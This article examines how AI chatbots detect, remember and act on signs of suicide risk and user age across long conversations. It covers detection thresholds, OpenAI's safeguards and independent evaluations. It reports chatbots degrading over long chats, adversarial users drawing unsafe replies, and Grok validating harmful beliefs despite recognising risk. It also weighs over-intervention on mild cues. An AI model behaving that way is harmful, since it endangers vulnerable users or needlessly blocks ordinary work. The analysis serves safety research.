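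Suppose a user mentions things like poor sleep and skipped meals in five separate messages, and each remark is four times as common among users at risk as among other users. One remark raises the probability that the user is at risk from 0.15% to 0.6%. All five multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises the probability to 61%. A model that judged each message separately would never get above 0.6%, and one that overlooked two of the five remarks would get to 9%. In real conversations, the probability would be lower than 61% because people who sleep badly for harmless reasons often eat badly too, so the remarks aren't independent evidence.

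Judging a user's risk from their remarks takes very little state tracking. Each remark adds a fixed amount to the estimate on a logarithmic scale, and the order doesn't matter, so the limits on tracking shuffled cups don't apply. Tracking whether the user has explicitly stated suicidal intent is even easier, because it only takes a latch, a memory that stays set once the statement is made. If a chatbot fails on five remarks, the network's depth is probably not the cause.

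### False alarms when the state is rare

A safeguard needs a threshold, the probability at which it triggers. The table shows three possible thresholds for a detector that checks a million users, 1,500 of whom (0.15%) are at risk. The detection rates are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | At-risk users caught | At-risk users missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
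| Low (catches 98%, wrongly flags 5% of others) | 1,470 | 30 | 49,925 | 3% |
| Medium (catches 90%, wrongly flags 1%) | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| High (catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1%) | 900 | 600 | about 1,000 | 47% |

The medium detector produces about seven false alarms for every user it correctly flags, despite its apparent accuracy, because users not at risk outnumber those at risk by more than 600 to 1. Raising the threshold removes most of the false alarms but quadruples the number of at-risk users the detector misses.

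The best threshold depends on how much harm each error does. If M is the harm of missing someone at risk and F is the harm of a false alarm, the safeguard should trigger when the probability that the user is at risk is above F/(F + M). If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold is about 1%. A gentle suggestion to talk to someone does little harm when it's unnecessary, so it can have a low threshold, but refusing to continue with the user's task needs a higher one.

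False alarms can harm users, though. *Beyond Simulations* (2026), an audit of the therapy chatbot Ash, told its automated judge that wrongly flagging someone as suicidal is "jarring and distressing". The judge flagged 576 of 10,000 real sessions for possible suicidal thinking or self-harm. Ash's own safety classifier had already flagged 300 of these. Clinicians reviewed the other 276 and confirmed 45. Adding the judge would therefore have caught 45 more sessions but raised 231 false alarms, about five for each session caught. The ratio would probably be worse for a general-purpose chatbot, where a smaller share of users is at risk.

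The audit in *Beyond Simulations* also found that the chatbot itself was a valuable second safeguard, directing the user to a crisis line in 42 of the 45 sessions that the classifier missed.

### Estimating a user's age

Age is an easier state in some ways, since it doesn't change during a conversation and the user can prove it. In January 2026, OpenAI began estimating users' ages on ChatGPT's consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a model uses signals such as stated age, account age and the times of day when the user is active. When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT applies the restrictions for teenagers, so OpenAI accepts restricting more adults by mistake in order to miss fewer minors.

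The age estimate can change, so an adult's account may suddenly come under the restrictions. The adult can then prove their age with a selfie or an identity document, which replaces the uncertain estimate with a stored fact. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT will not estimate their age again.

ChatGPT's age detection makes errors in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* cites a Wall Street Journal report that it mistook minors for adults about 12% of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck with the restrictions for teenagers.

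OpenAI tests separately whether its models follow the rules for teenagers. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.99 out of 1 on difficult conversations about self-harm and 0.81 on those about eating disorders. The failures in these tests come from how the model treats a teenager, so a better age estimate wouldn't fix them.

### OpenAI's figures for long conversations

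OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In its example, ChatGPT correctly points to a suicide hotline when a user first mentions intent, but after many more messages gives an answer that violates the safeguards. The model had detected the user's state, so the later failure must be in remembering it or acting on it. Agents' compliance with operators' rules decays similarly in long sessions.

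By October, OpenAI was reporting that an updated GPT-5 complied with the company's standards in 91% of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, up from 77%. For psychosis, mania and similar conditions, compliance rose from 27% to 92%. However, clinicians who judged the same responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, so the standard is uncertain.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. In the test it describes, users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide. Such a request reveals the danger by itself, so a high score doesn't show that a model can combine faint signs from earlier messages. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 system card* reports that the company's long tests typically include bad replies from older models earlier in the conversation. These tests therefore check whether a new model avoids following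 the bad example, which is a separate skill.

Some changes since August 2025 affect the software around the model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* announced a plan to send conversations with signs of acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. By October, OpenAI was rerouting sensitive conversations to safer models.

OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) introduced safety summaries. A separate model writes short factual notes about earlier signs of serious risk, and ChatGPT can use them in later conversations for a limited time. This resembles the guard that stores an agent's rules outside the conversation, but here the software stores the state. An error in the notes can also carry over into later conversations. The notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy across more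 than 4,000 evaluations.

With the update, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 50% within long conversations and by 39% across separate ones. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 20% to 30% or from 60% to 90%. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between responses with and without the summaries. This suggests the summaries rarely disrupt these chats, although the average could hide a few distressing false alarms.

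Progress hasn't been steady. The August 2026 system card reports tests in which a simulated user adapts to the model's replies to try to draw out unsafe ones. On self-harm, 96.7% of the previous default model's replies complied with policy, compared with 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's, so the violation rate tripled. If violations were independent, the share of conversations with ten compliant replies in a row would fall from 71% to 35%. OpenAI saw no such increase in experiments with real users and was still investigating the difference. Most real users aren't adversarial, but rare failures are also hard to detect in ordinary traffic.

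OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes the model as safer than GPT-5.6 Sol in high-risk cases where the danger emerges from context. Peart and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of conversations involving suicide and self-harm, compared with 56% for Opus 4.1. The two companies use different tests, so their percentages aren't comparable.

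### The same five cues, together or spread out

Peart and colleagues ran the most informative independent test of gradual disclosure. They wrote a conversation in which a user asks for help with everyday tasks, such as replying to a friend or cooking with what's in the kitchen. They and three mental health support workers developed nine sets of five cues, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. One of the milder cues for depression is "sorry slow, not sleeping well".

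One version put all five cues in message 21, and the other put one cue in each of messages 1, 6, 11, 16 and 21. Another model graded the reply to message 21 on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. Two of the support workers had decided which step each case required. The table shows how often replies met that standard and how often they at least suggested that the user seek support.

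| Model | Met standard, cues together | Met standard, cues spread out | Suggested support, cues together | Suggested support, cues spread out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 100% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 100% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 100% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 96% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 100% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 94% | 57% |

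The support workers barely changed their expectations when the cues were spread out, so the drop isn't a sensible adjustment to weaker evidence. Slight differences in wording don't explain it either, because the drop remained when the researchers repeated the cues word for word.

GPT-5.5 still suggested support in 71% of the conversations with scattered cues, so it usually detected at least one cue. But message 21 always contained a cue, and a model could have responded to that cue alone. Its reply would then be too weak for the whole pattern, as the 3% result suggests.

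The design probably makes some models look worse than they are. The researchers scored only the reply to message 21, so a model got no credit for urging the user to see a doctor at message 16, and it may have been less likely to repeat the advice. They also tested the models without reasoning, system prompts or the safeguards that developers add to their products.

The scoring also can't detect overreaction to mild cues, because any reply at least as strong as required met the standard. A model that interrupted the task at any mention of a bad night's sleep would have scored 100%. Peart and colleagues recommend adding conversations with mild remarks that don't indicate risk even when taken together. This would show whether Claude Opus 5 combines the evidence better or has a lower threshold for intervening.

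### Detecting, remembering and acting

Peart and colleagues suggest that guidelines may explain part of the difference between developers. Anthropic asks Claude to offer information that users would want but haven't requested, whereas OpenAI's guidelines put more weight on what the user asked for. If so, a model could recognise the user's distress and still finish the task without saying much about it. Their experiment can't show whether this happened or the model failed to connect the cues.

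Detection is the easiest part to isolate because researchers can ask for a judgement instead of advice. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) inserted statements with or without suicidal thinking after up to 200 turns of therapy transcripts and synthetic ones. Forty-nine models and eight clinicians then classified the statements. The models got worse as the preceding conversation grew longer, while the clinicians' score stayed at 0.86. The score combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect. At 200 turns, eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians.

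Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the loss on the therapy transcripts for the strongest models, but only 38% in an adversarial context. The reminder added no new information about the person, so most of the decline in ordinary therapy conversations seems to come from models losing track of the task.

It is harder to establish whether models retain what a user said earlier. For *Context presentation and native conversation structure in large language model responses*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) wrote eight sequences of five messages in which suicide risk gradually becomes clearer. Experts decided by which message a chatbot had to direct the user to real-world help. The researchers gave each sequence to ChatGPT, Gemini and Doubao in three ways.

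| What the chatbot received | Appropriate help in time |
|---|---|
| Only the latest message, in a new conversation | 10 of 24 |
| A normal conversation | 12 of 24 |
| All messages so far in one prompt, with an instruction to consider them all | 21 of 24 |

The chatbots did hardly better with a normal conversation, which contains everything the user has said, than with the latest message alone. They could evidently use the earlier messages, since they did so when these came in a single prompt. But that prompt also told them to consider everything and left out their own earlier replies, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped. ChatGPT, running GPT-5.6 Sol, did equally well with the normal conversation and the single prompt, an encouraging result but one based on eight short sequences.

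*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of chatbots failing to act on a risk they recognise. The study ran 960 conversations of 20 turns each between deployed chatbots and simulated users in a suicidal crisis, and scored recognition of the risk separately from harmful behaviour. Grok 4.3 recognised the risk in 85% of conversations and Claude Sonnet 5 in about 88%. But Grok's replies contained at least five instances of harmful behaviour, such as validating harmful beliefs, in 82.5% of conversations, compared with 10% for Claude. Grok must therefore have both recognised the risk and repeatedly behaved harmfully in at least two thirds of its conversations.

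This separation is imperfect because the judge inferred recognition from the chatbot's reply, so a model that detected the risk without showing it would count as having missed it. A conversation could also count as recognised even if the chatbot missed the risk in up to 40% of the relevant turns, and some of the harmful replies may have come in those turns. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), a test with 16 conversations about delusions, similarly gives separate scores for confirming the delusion, enabling harm and offering help. All three scores describe what the model wrote, so they can't show what it had inferred about the user.

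OpenAI's safety summaries address another cause, which is that the warning signs may have come in an earlier conversation. Without a summary, the model can't detect or remember those signs because they aren't in its input. The 39% improvement across conversations is therefore weak evidence about state tracking. The 50% improvement within long conversations is more relevant, but OpenAI also trained the model to use context more carefully, and the published figures don't separate the effects of the two changes.

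Replaying failed conversations, as suggested earlier for agents, could separate these causes. The replay would add an accurate list of the user's earlier remarks to the latest message. If this fixed the reply, the model had failed to connect the remarks. If the model still continued with the task, even though it identified the user as at risk when asked separately, the problem would mostly be that it didn't act on the risk it had recognized.
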